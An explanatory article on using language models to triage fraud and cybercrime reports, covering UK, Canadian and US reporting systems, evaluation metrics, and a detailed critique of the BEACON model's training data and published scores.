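# Language Models for Sorting Cybercrime and Fraud Reports: Reliability, Explanations and Auditability

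## How fraud reports are sorted and what a language model adds

In policing, triage means sorting incoming reports by type and urgency to decide which ones officers investigate, which they pass to another body and which they close. Fraud and cybercrime reports need a lot of triage because victims file so many of them, usually through a national website or phone line, and many contain no lead that a detective could follow. Most reports include a narrative, a free-text account of what happened in the words of a victim, call handler or officer. Reporting centres have long sorted reports using drop-down menus, scoring rules and staff who read them. Some police bodies are now building language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to sort reports by the content of their narratives.

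### One report, from form to outcome

In an invented case, a 71-year-old retired bookkeeper in Hull meets a man on a dating site. Over four months he persuades her to move £38,000 into a fake trading website. She fills in the online form of Action Fraud, which was the national reporting centre for England, Wales and Northern Ireland until Report Fraud replaced it in the winter of 2025–26. She picks the one about dating from a long list of fraud types. She leaves the box for the suspect's bank details empty because she thinks the money went to "the website", but she gives the account number halfway through her narrative. Near the end she mentions that he wants a £6,000 release fee by Friday, and that she no longer sees much point in anything.

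Action Fraud had no power to investigate. In its guidance for victims, Action Fraud (2021) said it issued a crime reference number and passed the report to the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, which the City of London Police ran. The bureau assessed the report against the Home Office Counting Rules, the standards police use to record crime, and then looked for matches with other reports.

*The scale and drivers of attrition in reported fraud and cyber crime* (Scholes, 2018), a Home Office study of reports made in 2013, gives the fullest public account of what came next. The bureau's software, Know Fraud, linked reports that shared a bank account number or a suspect's name into networks. It then scored each network for usable details, such as an account, a phone number or a vehicle registration. A second set of rules picked out cases that mattered for other reasons, including any loss above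 £100,000. A report that met neither test did not go to a reviewer.

Under those rules, the bookkeeper's report stays in the database because the account box is empty and the loss is too small, and she eventually gets a letter. If she had typed the account number into the right box, the software might have matched her report to those of a dozen other victims who paid the same account. A crime reviewer, a trained member of police staff, would then have read the whole network of linked reports and judged whether it offered definite lines of enquiry. If it did, the reviewer would have sent it to a police force, perhaps one far from Hull. That force would have triaged it again by threat, risk, harm and local priorities before any detective opened it.

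According to Scholes's percentages, of every 1,000 crimes reported to Action Fraud between April and September 2013, about 440 reached a reviewer, 180 went on to a force or a body such as Trading Standards, and 29 ended in a recorded outcome such as a charge or caution. The last figure is probably too low because many forces were not regularly returning their results at the time. Action Fraud's successor, Report Fraud, keeps the same broad order. Its *Victim resources* describes systems that assess incoming reports and experts who decide whether a report has enough information to send to a force. Victims can now add details later and trigger a new assessment.

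### How many reports, and how many reach an investigator

*Report Fraud*, Cavaglieri's article for the consumer group Which?, compares an official estimate of 4.1 million fraud incidents in England and Wales in the year to June 2025 with the 302,280 reports that Action Fraud took in the same period. In the year to March 2025, police forces received 50,715 fraud offences for investigation, and 5,530 of those led to a charge or summons.

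The 50,715 offences referred to police forces are 4% of all recorded fraud, but that total of 1,225,778 also includes records from two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance. If nearly all the referrals began as reports to Action Fraud, the share of Action Fraud reports that reached a force would be closer to one in six.

The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre received over 112,000 reports in 2025, with losses of more than $704 million in Canadian dollars, according to its *Top 10 frauds in 2025* (2026). Only 5% to 10% of frauds are reported, according to the Competition Bureau's *Fraud Prevention Month to bring hidden crime into the spotlight* (2026). The centre's *2024 Annual Statistical Report* records 108,878 reports for that year, of which the centre had processed only 47% by the end of January 2025. It defines an unprocessed report as an online report that staff have not reviewed. However, *Canadian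 Anti-Fraud Centre fraud reporting*, a page by the RCMP, the federal police, states that intake analysts review all submitted reports. That seems consistent with the 47% figure only if analysts review some reports much later.

The 2025 figures suggest that the gap has not closed. The ten most frequent fraud types add up to about 33,000 reports, and the tenth has 1,093. The centre documents a little over 30 types, so the remaining types, each with no more reports than the tenth, cannot plausibly account for the missing 79,000. Most likely the table, like the previous year's statistics, leaves out reports that nobody had processed.

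In the United States, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, almost 3,000 a day, with losses of $20.877 billion. Republican members of the House Financial Services Committee say the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, received over 3 million fraud reports in the same year. They also counted more than a dozen separate federal complaint centres. The share of reports that reaches an investigator nationally can't be calculated from these figures because there is no reliable total. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Consumer Protection* (2025) that data problems kept the main agencies from calculating even their own exact number of scam complaints.

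### What a low rank does to a case

Triage does not determine guilt, and a court will require evidence however the software labels a report. But a low rank can decide the outcome of a case in practice, because the report may sit unread while shop cameras record over their footage and a victim who is still sending money gets no phone call. Unlike someone wrongly charged, a victim whose report ranks low has no lawyer or hearing, and may not know that the report was ranked at all.

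Action Fraud is the best-documented example. For Which?'s *Scam victims ignored by police fraud reporting system*, reporters asked the City of London Police to guarantee that a person read every report at some point, but the force would not. It replied that in a minority of cases, where the victim had left out information such as suspect or bank details, the report "may not be reviewed by a person". Victims who were too distressed to fill in the form fully were therefore less likely to have their reports read by a person.

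The same investigation describes a victim of debit card fraud whose money kept disappearing during periods away from home. Some of the transactions took place in local shops, where cameras might have identified the thief. The report did not meet Action Fraud's threshold. A retired officer working in victim support then encouraged the victim to go to the local force, and police arrested the person he had suspected. Which? relied on unnamed sources for this, and one case cannot give an error rate. But it does show that a report with obvious leads could fall below the threshold, and that a serving police inspector who followed it up could find out only that it had done so.

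Victims learned even less, often waiting months for a letter saying that the police could identify no viable line of enquiry. Other reports were held up before anyone could rank them. Which?'s *Hundreds of thousands of fraud reports delayed in police IT backlog* (2020) found that nearly half a million reports from Cifas had never reached the bureau, and Computer Weekly's *Know Fraud database became backlog dump* describes reports that stayed in the database after the system quarantined them as a security risk.

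The City of London Police report better figures for the replacement. They say the average time for review, referral decisions and victim updates fell from 37 days to five in the first half of 2026, and that more than 180,000 victims received an outcome, with an explanation where the case had closed. These are the force's own figures about its own service, and they measure speed and contact with victims, not how often the decisions were right.

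### What a language model is, and how it comes to label a report

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. What it learns is stored in a huge set of numbers called weights. If the model is given a victim's narrative followed by "The type of fraud is", the words it predicts next serve as an answer. Developers train current models further so that they also follow instructions.

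There are two main ways to make such a model sort reports. *Prompting* leaves the model's weights unchanged. Someone gives the model a narrative with instructions in ordinary language, perhaps with a few worked examples, and it replies with a label. An agency can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, and the labels may immediately become more or less accurate. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training the model further on examples of one task, here narratives paired with labels. This takes more work, and the model also learns any errors in the examples, such as wrong categories that victims picked and nobody corrected.

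A *label* is a category that a person or model assigns to a narrative, such as "investment fraud" or "victim at risk". Labels are only as clear as their written definitions in the *codebook*, which includes examples and exclusions to show when each label applies. The FBI prints a short codebook at the back of its annual report. Its definition of "data breach", for instance, covers intrusions to obtain confidential information but excludes intrusions into personally owned computers and accounts.

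The FBI also allows only one crime type per complaint, but the bookkeeper's report fits two. She sent money because she believed she was in a relationship, which fits the FBI's definition of confidence fraud. She also invested on false information, which fits investment fraud. The Canadian centre calls this combination relationship investment fraud and treats it as a kind of relationship scam. Without such a rule in the codebook, two careful people can label her report differently without either making a mistake. A model's apparent error on such a report may therefore only reflect a gap in the definitions.

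Many systems also produce a *rationale*, the model's written reason for the label it has assigned. In the bookkeeper's case, the rationale might be "The victim sent savings to a trading site on the advice of someone she met online."

### Counting right and wrong labels

In this example with invented numbers, a model reads 1,000 reports and flags those in which the victim seems to be at risk. Careful human readers then determine for all 1,000 reports whether the victim is actually at risk.

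| | Victim at risk | Victim not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the report | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all reports that fit the label (here 50 of 1,000, or 5%). *Precision* is the share of flagged reports that fit the label (40 of 80, or 50%). *Recall* is the share of reports fitting the label that are flagged (40 of 50, or 80%).

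Staff notice poor precision quickly because they spend their day reading false alarms. Poor recall is much harder to notice, since the ten missed victims are among 920 reports that nobody has a reason to open. Neither problem is visible from accuracy alone. The model in the table classifies 950 of the 1,000 reports correctly, or 95%, but a program that never flagged any report would have the same accuracy.

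### Four different jobs

"Using AI to sort fraud reports" can mean at least four things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

**Naming the fraud type** is the usual starting point because victims' own choices are unreliable. In interviews for Code for Canada's *Helping the RCMP NC3 Use AI to Process Fraud & Cybercrime Reports*, staff said that people often select the wrong incident type, and that someone at the centre must then review the entire report to correct it. Code for Canada, a non-profit, built a simple prototype to suggest the right type, and the RCMP later developed its own model. A codebook provides the standard for checking the types assigned.

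**Extracting facts.** The model pulls out account numbers, phone numbers, names, dates and sums. This is the easiest task to check, because a reader can look for each detail in the narrative. It might also have helped the bookkeeper. Scholes found that people entered details in the wrong fields of the Action Fraud form, so the automatic scoring could miss reports that would otherwise have passed. A model can recover a number entered in the wrong field, but not one the victim left out.

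**Flagging danger to the victim.** Action Fraud ran what its managers described to Which? as a "risk word search" for words linked to mental health, suicide or terrorism. The bookkeeper used no such word, but she wrote that she no longer saw much point in anything and that a payment was due on Friday. A model that takes in whole sentences is more likely to catch this than a word list, though testing is needed to show how much more likely. A miss does more harm here than in any of the other jobs.

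**Ranking for investigation.** The right ranking depends on facts outside the narrative (how many detectives are free, what else has come in that week) and on what the police want the ranking to achieve, so no codebook can supply it. Scholes found that the rules for large losses and special fraud types sent reviewers more cases than the scoring of usable details did, yet the cases that reviewers passed to forces had more often met the scoring threshold. Scholes concluded that the scoring was far better at identifying viable crimes, which is true if the aim is to find solvable cases. But the other rules existed partly to find badly harmed victims, whose cases may be unsolvable. A model trained on past referrals would reproduce whichever aim the reviewers had followed, along with their blind spots.

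### The case for automation, and three doubts

The volume of reports is a strong argument for having a machine read them. Commander Karen Baxter, then the national coordinator for economic crime, told Which? that her staff could not go through all 800,000 contacts a year, and that a manual first reading would leave urgent cases waiting in the queue. Her second point is the better one, because without a machine to read everything, a report is often read too late or not at all. About half of Canada's 2024 reports had not been read by anyone when the Canadian centre compiled its statistics.

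Speed matters to the bookkeeper because of Friday. Consistency matters because dozens of staff, working from memory and under pressure, will come to apply the same definitions differently. A fixed model with a fixed prompt should vary less, though it will also repeat the same error on every similar report. Software can also link cases by comparing details across a whole national database. This matters because a single loss of £900 may not justify an investigation, but 300 such losses into one account might.

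Better sorting changes which cases reach fraud investigators but does little to increase how many they can take on. *A review of ‘Fraud: Time to choose’*, by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, put the number of police personnel working on fraud investigation at 1,618 full-time posts, under 1% of all police personnel, while fraud made up over a third of estimated crime.

The first concern about using a language model to sort reports is *reliability*. A model may do well on tidy test examples but badly on real narratives, which are long, misspelt and sometimes written in distress. Human review does not always correct the model's mistakes, because people tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias.

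Explaining why a report received a particular label is a separate problem. Action Fraud's scoring rules were crude, but someone with access to them could in principle work out that a report had failed because a box was empty. A language model has no such list of rules to check. It can write a fluent rationale for any label, but that rationale may have little to do with what produced the label. Reading it could make a victim or supervisor more confident without helping them understand the decision.

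The remaining doubt is *auditability*, meaning whether someone can establish afterwards how a label was produced and what staff did with it. The old system was already weak on this. Scholes found problems in how the bureau recorded its reviewers' decisions, and had great difficulty getting even a list of the crimes it had sent to forces because of how it stored its data. A language model adds more to keep track of. If the bookkeeper complains a year later, someone will need to find the model version that labelled her report, the prompt and codebook in use that day, the model's label and rationale, and the name of whoever closed the case.

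## BEACON: a model fine-tuned on cybercrime narratives

BEACON's developers, who presented it in December 2025, fine-tuned a small, openly available language model on 1,500 invented victim narratives. Given a new narrative, BEACON answers yes or no for each of 20 labels and writes a rationale for every yes. The developers report that training raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.84. The improvement is probably real, but the published scores fit a test on 32 narratives, not the 144 that the developers describe. A rule that made no use of the narrative would have scored 0.75.

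### What BEACON labels

Fourteen of the labels are stages of a crime. The first is Reconnaissance, in which the offender finds out about the victim. Later stages include Initial Contact, Exfiltration, in which money or data leaves the victim, and finally Impact, the harm that results. The list closely follows the stages in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of how intruders attack computer networks, and some of the names fit fraud awkwardly. Escalation, for example, means the offender reuses stolen information to commit further fraud, which the victim may never see.

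The other six labels are kinds of psychological manipulation: Fear and Intimidation, Phantom Riches (promises of implausible gains), Authority and Social Proof, Urgency and Scarcity, Consistency and Reciprocity, and Emotional Exploitation. The developers based these labels on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, and on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion.

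The bookkeeper's report would carry many of these labels. The message on the dating site is Initial Contact, and the four months of courtship are both Persistence and Emotional Exploitation. The £38,000 counts as Exfiltration and Impact, and the fee due by Friday is Urgency.

BEACON describes how a crime worked. Its developers expect these descriptions to help police triage reports and link cases that share a method, but they did not test either use. BEACON does not directly do any of the four sorting jobs, which are naming the fraud type, extracting account numbers, flagging victims in danger and ranking cases. The developers' formal description treats the fraud type as something the model is already given.

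### Training on invented narratives

The developers could not find enough detailed first-person accounts to train on, and they estimate that labelling 1,500 narratives would have taken 375 hours, at 15 minutes per narrative for all 20 labels. They therefore had two commercial language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the narratives. They used two so that the stories would not all share one style.

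Each request to these models specified a fraud type (out of ten), a main stage (out of 14) and a main kind of manipulation (out of six). The developers asked for one or two stories for each of the 840 combinations. Each request also included definitions of all the labels and a random element to vary the victim, the details of the fraud and the writing style. The model returned the story with a yes or no for every label and a reason for every yes.

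Using synthetic narratives guarantees examples of rare stages that might barely appear in a few hundred real reports. It also keeps real victims' accounts out of the training data. But the same model wrote each story and its labels, so BEACON learned to apply labels such as "Discovery" and "Emotional Exploitation" the way GPT-4o-mini and Gemini do. The developers made random checks and corrected inconsistencies, but nobody labelled the 1,500 narratives independently.

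Asking for every combination equally often also produces narratives of crimes that hardly exist. The developers observe that Reconnaissance is absent from most advertisement fraud, because the offender learns about the victim only after the victim clicks. They still requested one or two advertisement frauds with Reconnaissance as the main stage for each of the six kinds of manipulation. To meet such a request, a model has to invent a story that fits it.

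The problem is worse if the invented stories also read differently from real ones. In *PsyScam*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) criticise scam research that relies on model-written data, because such data often fails to reflect real exchanges between scammers and victims. They instead collected reports from public complaint sites, and found them full of grammatical errors, emotional language and irrelevant detail. BEACON's training stories are 12 to 25 lines long, and each had to contain the manipulation specified in the request.

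The developers say in some places that about 80% of the training data was synthetic, but elsewhere they say that all 1,500 training narratives were synthetic and that they kept the real ones for testing. Their training settings support the second account, because about 281 steps of 16 narratives each make almost exactly three passes through 1,500 narratives. The developers therefore seem to have fine-tuned BEACON only on synthetic narratives.

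### How QLoRA adapts the model

The developers started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a model with about seven billion weights that anyone can download. Adjusting all the weights would need expensive hardware, so they used QLoRA (quantized low-rank adaptation), which makes fine-tuning possible on a single graphics card.

QLoRA compresses the original weights by rounding each to one of 16 levels. This shrinks the model to 4.37 gigabytes, less than a third of its usual size. QLoRA then keeps those weights fixed and trains a small correction to them.

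The weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. If W is one of these matrices, with d rows and k columns, the corrected matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same size as W, so the two can be added together. The saving comes from choosing a small r, which is 32 in BEACON. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 262,000. Training changes only B and A. (The model also multiplies BA by a fixed factor, here 2, before adding it.)

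The correction is "low-rank" because BA can change W in at most r independent directions, however large W is. This limit would be severe for a model learning language from scratch, but it matters less for a model already trained on English that only has to learn a new set of labels and an answer format.

BEACON's corrections contain about 67 million numbers, 0.93% the size of the original model. Training took about 30 hours on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A police force could afford that, and could run the finished model on its own premises without sending victims' accounts to an outside company.

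### One training loss for labels and rationales

BEACON writes its answer as ordinary text, with a block for each label that contains "Yes" or "No" and then a reason. A short program then turns this text into 20 decisions. A more traditional classifier would have a separate output for each label, and its training would penalise each wrong label directly.

Training therefore works in the same way as for any language model. The model receives a prompt x, which holds the instructions and the narrative, and has to predict the reference answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, is

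L = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

T is the number of tokens in the reference answer, yₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token adds almost nothing to the loss when p is close to 1, and it adds more as p falls. Prompt tokens do not count toward the loss.

The developers present this as an advantage because the model learns the stages, the manipulation and the rationales together from one objective. But the formula gives the labels no extra weight. A "Yes" may be a single token followed by a 20-token rationale, so most of the training goes into wording the rationales. The developers did not train a version on labels alone, which would have shown whether training on rationales improves the labelling, worsens it or makes no difference.

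### The test and the published scores

For the test, the developers collected about 50 articles from the Times of India website for each of ten types of fraud. Most were statistics, policy announcements or general warnings. Only eight to ten per type described a case in enough detail to label, and the developers report a total of about 144.

Ten types with at most ten articles each would make at most 100 narratives, not 144. The developers say elsewhere that language models "augmented" a small subset of the test narratives to vary the language, which may explain some of the difference. The test narratives are also supposed to be first-person victim accounts of 12 to 25 lines. Newspapers do not usually write in that form, so the articles were presumably rewritten. The test is still more demanding than one on more synthetic stories would have been, but it does not measure how well the model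 handles what victims type into a reporting form.

Three annotators from the research team labelled the test narratives in joint sessions and settled disagreements by consensus. The developers chose this over having the annotators work separately and measuring how often they agreed.

The developers compared BEACON with the original Mistral model. Mistral received a prompt of about 2,000 tokens that defined all 20 labels. BEACON received about 50 tokens and no definitions, because it was supposed to have learned them. The developers give conflicting values for some of the other settings. BEACON was more accurate than Mistral on 19 of the 20 labels and equally accurate on Consistency and Reciprocity. Its rationales were also closer to the reference rationales.

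The clearest failure was Escalation, where recall fell from 0.89 to 0.11. The developers openly call this a collapse. They suggest that Escalation was rare in the training data and that the model confused it with Exfiltration and Impact, which often occur in the same crime. The confusion is plausible, but the claim of rarity is harder to accept because the sampling scheme made Escalation the main stage of about one training story in 14, the same as every other stage.

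### The scores fit 32 narratives

Published scores for a yes-or-no label can be checked against each other because they all come from the same four counts of correct and incorrect answers. The method in Fazekas and Kovács (2023), *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, takes the stated size of the test set and searches for whole-number counts that would produce every reported score after rounding. If none exist, either the scores or the description of the test must be wrong.

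BEACON's published accuracies, two for each of the 20 labels, are all multiples of 1/32 rounded to two decimals. For example, 0.59 is 19/32, 0.84 is 27/32 and 0.97 is 31/32. Only about a third of two-decimal numbers have this property, so it is very unlikely that all 40 accuracies have it by chance.

Precision and recall rule out 144 narratives, which accuracy alone could not do, since almost any two-decimal accuracy is possible with that many. For the Pivoting label, the original Mistral model has an accuracy of 0.75, a precision of 0.11 and a recall of 1.00. With 144 narratives, an accuracy of 0.75 means 36 errors. A recall of 1.00 means that Mistral missed no real cases, so all 36 errors were false alarms. Finding four real cases would then give a precision of 4/40, or 0.10, and finding five would give 5/41, or 0.12, so no whole number of cases gives 0.11. With 32 narratives, one real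 case and eight false alarms give a precision of 1/9, which rounds to 0.11, and an accuracy of 24/32, or exactly 0.75.

The other labels also fit 32. Emotional Exploitation is a useful one to work through because it shows the largest gain in the whole table, from an accuracy of 0.31 to 0.91. Before fine-tuning, its precision was 0.27 and its recall 0.70. The only counts that fit 32 narratives are these:

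| Mistral before fine-tuning | Emotional Exploitation present | Not present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Model answers no | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 22 | 32 |

Precision is 7/26, or 0.27, and recall is 7/10. These counts match the published accuracy of 0.31, because the model was right 7 + 3 = 10 times out of 32.

After fine-tuning, precision was 1.00 and recall was still 0.70. BEACON found seven of the ten real cases, the same number as Mistral, and raised no false alarms. The developers take the improvement as a sign that BEACON picks up subtle emotional cues that the original model handled poorly. The counts point to a simpler explanation, which is that Mistral labelled almost everything as positive and fine-tuning corrected this.

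The developers do not explain why their table should fit 32 narratives. They state that the model processed the test narratives in batches of 32, so the table may cover only one batch, but that is a guess. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, warn that scores which fail a check like this do not by themselves show that the experiment was wrong. For instance, scores averaged over several parts of a test set can fail a check that assumes a single set. Averaging seems unlikely here, since one set of 32 reproduces every row. Either the file of individual predictions or a corrected table would resolve the question.

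### Comparison with the commoner answer

These counts let us compare BEACON with a simple rule that gives every narrative the same answer for a given label, yes if most test narratives carry the label and no otherwise. The table shows how many of the 32 answers each method gets right. All the figures follow from the published scores.

| Label | Narratives with the label | Mistral right | BEACON right | Commoner answer right |
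|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 17 | 19 | 25 | 17 |
| Resource Development | 21 | 16 | 22 | 21 |
| Initial Contact | 32 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Detonation | 31 | 26 | 31 | 31 |
| Persistence | 17 | 20 | 27 | 17 |
| Escalation | 9 | 15 | 22 | 23 |
| Defense Evasion | 15 | 18 | 27 | 17 |
| Credential Harvesting | 7 | 23 | 28 | 25 |
| Discovery | 7 | 14 | 28 | 25 |
| Pivoting | 1 | 24 | 31 | 31 |
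| Collection | 12 | 21 | 24 | 20 |
| Command and Control | 23 | 16 | 25 | 23 |
| Exfiltration | 31 | 16 | 30 | 31 |
| Impact | 30 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| Fear and Intimidation | 25 | 20 | 28 | 25 |
| Phantom Riches | 17 | 25 | 26 | 17 |
| Authority and Social Proof | 25 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| Urgency and Scarcity | 28 | 22 | 23 | 28 |
| Consistency and Reciprocity | 12 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Emotional Exploitation | 10 | 10 | 29 | 22 |
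| **Total (of 640)** | **370** | **409** | **539** | **480** |

Mistral gets 409 of the 640 decisions right (64%) and BEACON gets 539 (84%). Always choosing the more common answer, without reading the narratives, would get 480 right (75%). Fine-tuning therefore added 130 correct decisions, but the first 71 only brought the model up to the level of that rule, so the remaining 59 are a better measure of what BEACON gets from the narratives.

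BEACON does worse than the rule on Escalation, Exfiltration and Urgency, and equals it on Initial Contact, Detonation, Pivoting and Impact. All 32 narratives carry the Initial Contact label, so answering yes every time gives a perfect score. The developers single out BEACON's perfect score on this label and credit it to the regular wording victims use to describe a first approach. BEACON also answered yes for all 32 narratives on Detonation and on Impact. Its scores on these three labels are among the highest in the table, but they are no evidence that it can tell a narrative with the label from one without.

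The comparison is a little unfair to BEACON because the rule relies on knowing which answer is more common in the test set. Accuracy also depends little on whether rare cases are found. On Pivoting, BEACON and the rule both get 31 answers right, but only BEACON finds the one real case.

Baygin and colleagues recommend also reporting balanced accuracy, which averages the share of real cases that the model finds and the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. A rule that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. On Escalation, BEACON found one of the nine real cases and correctly left 21 of the other 23 narratives unflagged, for a balanced accuracy of 0.51. Its answers on that label are close to worthless by either measure. Mistral's earlier recall of 0.89 is not impressive either, since the model flagged 24 of the 32 narratives to find eight real cases.

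BEACON's advantage over the rule comes mainly from five labels: Persistence, Defense Evasion, Phantom Riches, Reconnaissance and Emotional Exploitation. On each, it gets seven to ten more answers right than the rule does. A fair number of narratives have each of these labels and a fair number don't, so the test can show whether the model distinguishes between them.

### More misses than false alarms

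Across all 20 labels combined, Mistral made 116 false alarms and missed 115 labels, while BEACON made 21 false alarms and missed 80. Precision rose from 0.69 to 0.93, and recall from 0.69 to 0.78.

These figures differ from the developers' published overall precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.84 for BEACON. The published figures match an average over the yes and no answers, weighted by how many narratives belong to each. Recall calculated that way always equals accuracy, so it doesn't measure how many real cases the model found. The developers also understate BEACON's performance on false alarms. They report that the share of its positive answers that are wrong fell from 36% to 14%, but the counts give a fall from 31% to 7%.

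The training data may explain why BEACON now tends to miss labels. The synthetic stories have an average of 4.2 stages and 2.1 kinds of manipulation each. In the test narratives, annotators found an average of 7.9 stages and 3.7 kinds of manipulation, while BEACON flagged 6.9 and 2.8. A model trained on sparsely labelled stories would be expected to leave labels out when people label more generously. This is the less convenient kind of error for a triage desk, because misses are harder to notice than false alarms.

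### Margins of error

The developers estimate the uncertainty in each F1 score, a single figure that combines precision and recall, with the formula

standard error = √(F1 × (1 − F1) / n)

where n is the number of test narratives. The result is largest when F1 is 0.5. With n = 144 it gives a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, and the developers conclude that a gain of 0.16 or more is very unlikely to be chance. With n = 32 the same formula gives a margin of 0.17, and the matching threshold for a gain is about 0.35.

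The developers list eight labels whose gains are well above their threshold. Four of these still pass the higher threshold: Defense Evasion, Pivoting, Emotional Exploitation and, narrowly, Command and Control. Pivoting's pass is based on a single real case. The formula is also rough, since it is meant for simple proportions and F1 is not one. For F1, Baygin and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which recalculates the score many times on random resamples of the test cases. The developers mention the bootstrap too, but the formula is the only calculation they present.

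They also describe the test as 2,880 separate decisions, 20 for each of 144 narratives, and take that number as a sign of statistical strength. Even the 640 decisions in the table are not independent, because one confusing narrative can cause errors in several labels at once. Baygin and colleagues illustrate how much this can matter with 700 invented measurements from ten people. Their range for accuracy is 0.83 to 0.88 when the measurements are treated as independent, but widens to 0.68 to 0.92 with the correct method, which resamples people rather than individual measurements.

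The overall improvement of 20 percentage points, with 19 labels rising and none falling, is still hard to attribute to chance, even with 32 narratives. The drop on Escalation also looks real, although it rests on nine cases, because BEACON missed at least seven of the eight that Mistral had found. But a police force should not rely on the scores for individual labels. A recall of 0.70 for Emotional Exploitation, for example, means that seven of ten cases were found, and one more or one fewer would change it by 0.10.

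### How well people agree on such labels

Every score above assumes that the annotators' consensus is correct, but without an agreement figure, its reliability is unknown. Wen, Ogot and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on a similar set of labels in *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud*. They wrote 11 yes-or-no questions about manipulation and applied them to 10,994 victim reports, most of them from public complaint sites. Two members of the research team, both trained in digital forensics, separately labelled 228 of the reports.

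They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The average was a respectable 0.68, but kappa varied widely between labels. The annotators agreed closely on whether the offender claimed to represent an organisation (0.88) and much less on whether the offender built an emotional bond (0.48) or gave the victim something to create a sense of obligation (0.49). Both labels with low agreement had few positive cases, which makes kappa unstable. The first is the nearest equivalent to BEACON's Emotional Exploitation, and the second to half of its Consistency and Reciprocity. If two trained people read such passages differently, an accuracy of 0.91 against one group's consensus may not hold against another's.

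BEACON's kappa with its annotators, calculated from the recovered counts, averages about 0.54 over the six manipulation labels, ranging from 0.16 on Urgency to 0.76 on Emotional Exploitation. Wen and colleagues gave a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, a detailed prompt and no fine-tuning, and its kappa with their annotators averaged 0.69. The labels and reports were different, so this comparison does not show that prompting is better, but it makes it doubtful that a police force needs 1,500 synthetic stories to label manipulation about as consistently as people do.

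The two sets of reports also differ in how often each tactic appears. Wen and colleagues' model found urgency in about 10% of reports and fear in 13%, while annotators found urgency in 28 of BEACON's 32 test narratives and fear in 25. Definitions explain some of the difference, since Wen and colleagues required explicit evidence in the text. Newspapers also pick dramatic cases. BEACON wrongly flagged urgency in two of the four test narratives that lacked it. Four narratives are far too few to estimate how many false alarms it would raise among thousands of ordinary reports, most of which would probably not mention urgency.

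BEACON's developers also compared it with only one alternative, the model they started from. Ma and colleagues compared several methods on 1,126 real scam reports labelled for nine persuasion techniques. The prompted language models did worst, with an F1 of 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.53 for Qwen3-30B. A support vector machine using weighted word counts, a much older method that needs less computing, reached 0.86, and RoBERTa, a small trained language model, reached 0.87. The trained systems had an advantage because they learned from reports in the same collection. Even so, a prompted model is easy to beat on this kind of task, and a word-count classifier trained on BEACON's 1,500 stories would have been an easy and informative comparison.

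### The developers' case and its limits

The developers argue that computer security frameworks describe what the offender did but not why the victim complied, while research on persuasion describes the pressure on the victim but not the stage of the crime at which it came. Investigators need both, and until now experts have had to work out the stages by hand. A model that labels both the stages and the pressure, and gives reasons, could help an officer understand a long narrative quickly. It could also show that two complaints describe the same method even if they share no account number.

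The argument for linking cases is the strongest. Action Fraud's software matched reports on details such as bank accounts, which offenders can change easily. A method is harder to change, particularly for a large operation that trains its workers from a script. But linking requires labels that differ from one fraud to another. Initial Contact, Detonation, Exfiltration and Impact appear in nearly every test narrative, so they can't separate one group of offenders from another. Labels such as Defense Evasion and Phantom Riches could, and BEACON did well on both.

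The developers acknowledge that synthetic narratives may not capture the variety of real crime, that the test set is small, and that the manipulation labels overlap, since victims often describe fear, urgency and emotional pressure in the same sentence. They also point out that victims can't describe what they never saw, which limits what any model can recover about stages such as Escalation and Command and Control. BEACON reads only text and has no access to call records or transaction logs. No study has yet tested it with investigators, though the developers plan one. They want officers to use its labels to support decisions, not as findings about guilt.

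They expect performance to "improve dramatically" with training on First Information Reports, the records that Indian police make when they register a serious complaint, because these have clearer timelines and more detail than news stories. Training on real reports would at least remove the mismatch between invented stories and actual cases. But police records have their own errors and omissions, and BEACON has not yet been trained or tested on any such records.

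## Tests on consumer complaints and police records

*BEACON* (2025) uses newspaper cases, but other researchers have tested language models on complaints written by consumers and on records that police officers typed during their work. The consumer complaints concern fraud, while the two most detailed police studies look for signs of vulnerability, such as mental ill health, in the people officers deal with. Many of the police studies' findings about how these models behave still apply to fraud reports.

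### A codebook in the prompt

*Using Codebooks to Detect Cybercrime Topics in Text Narratives* (Chai, Sun and Staddon, 2026) tests whether a model labels complaints better when its prompt includes a codebook written for people. The study is aimed at US state and city governments, which often cannot afford to train their own model and are receiving more of this work as federal agencies lose staff.

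The complaints came from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that takes complaints about banks and other financial companies. One set had 1,357 complaints, of which 187 (13.8%) described an impostor scam, where the offender poses as a trusted organisation, an official or a relative. The other had 981 complaints, of which 427 (43.5%) described identity theft. The researchers labelled both sets themselves, using codebooks refined on 100 shared examples for each topic. The impostor codebook excludes romance scams because the offender wins trust in another way, so the retired bookkeeper's report would get a "no".

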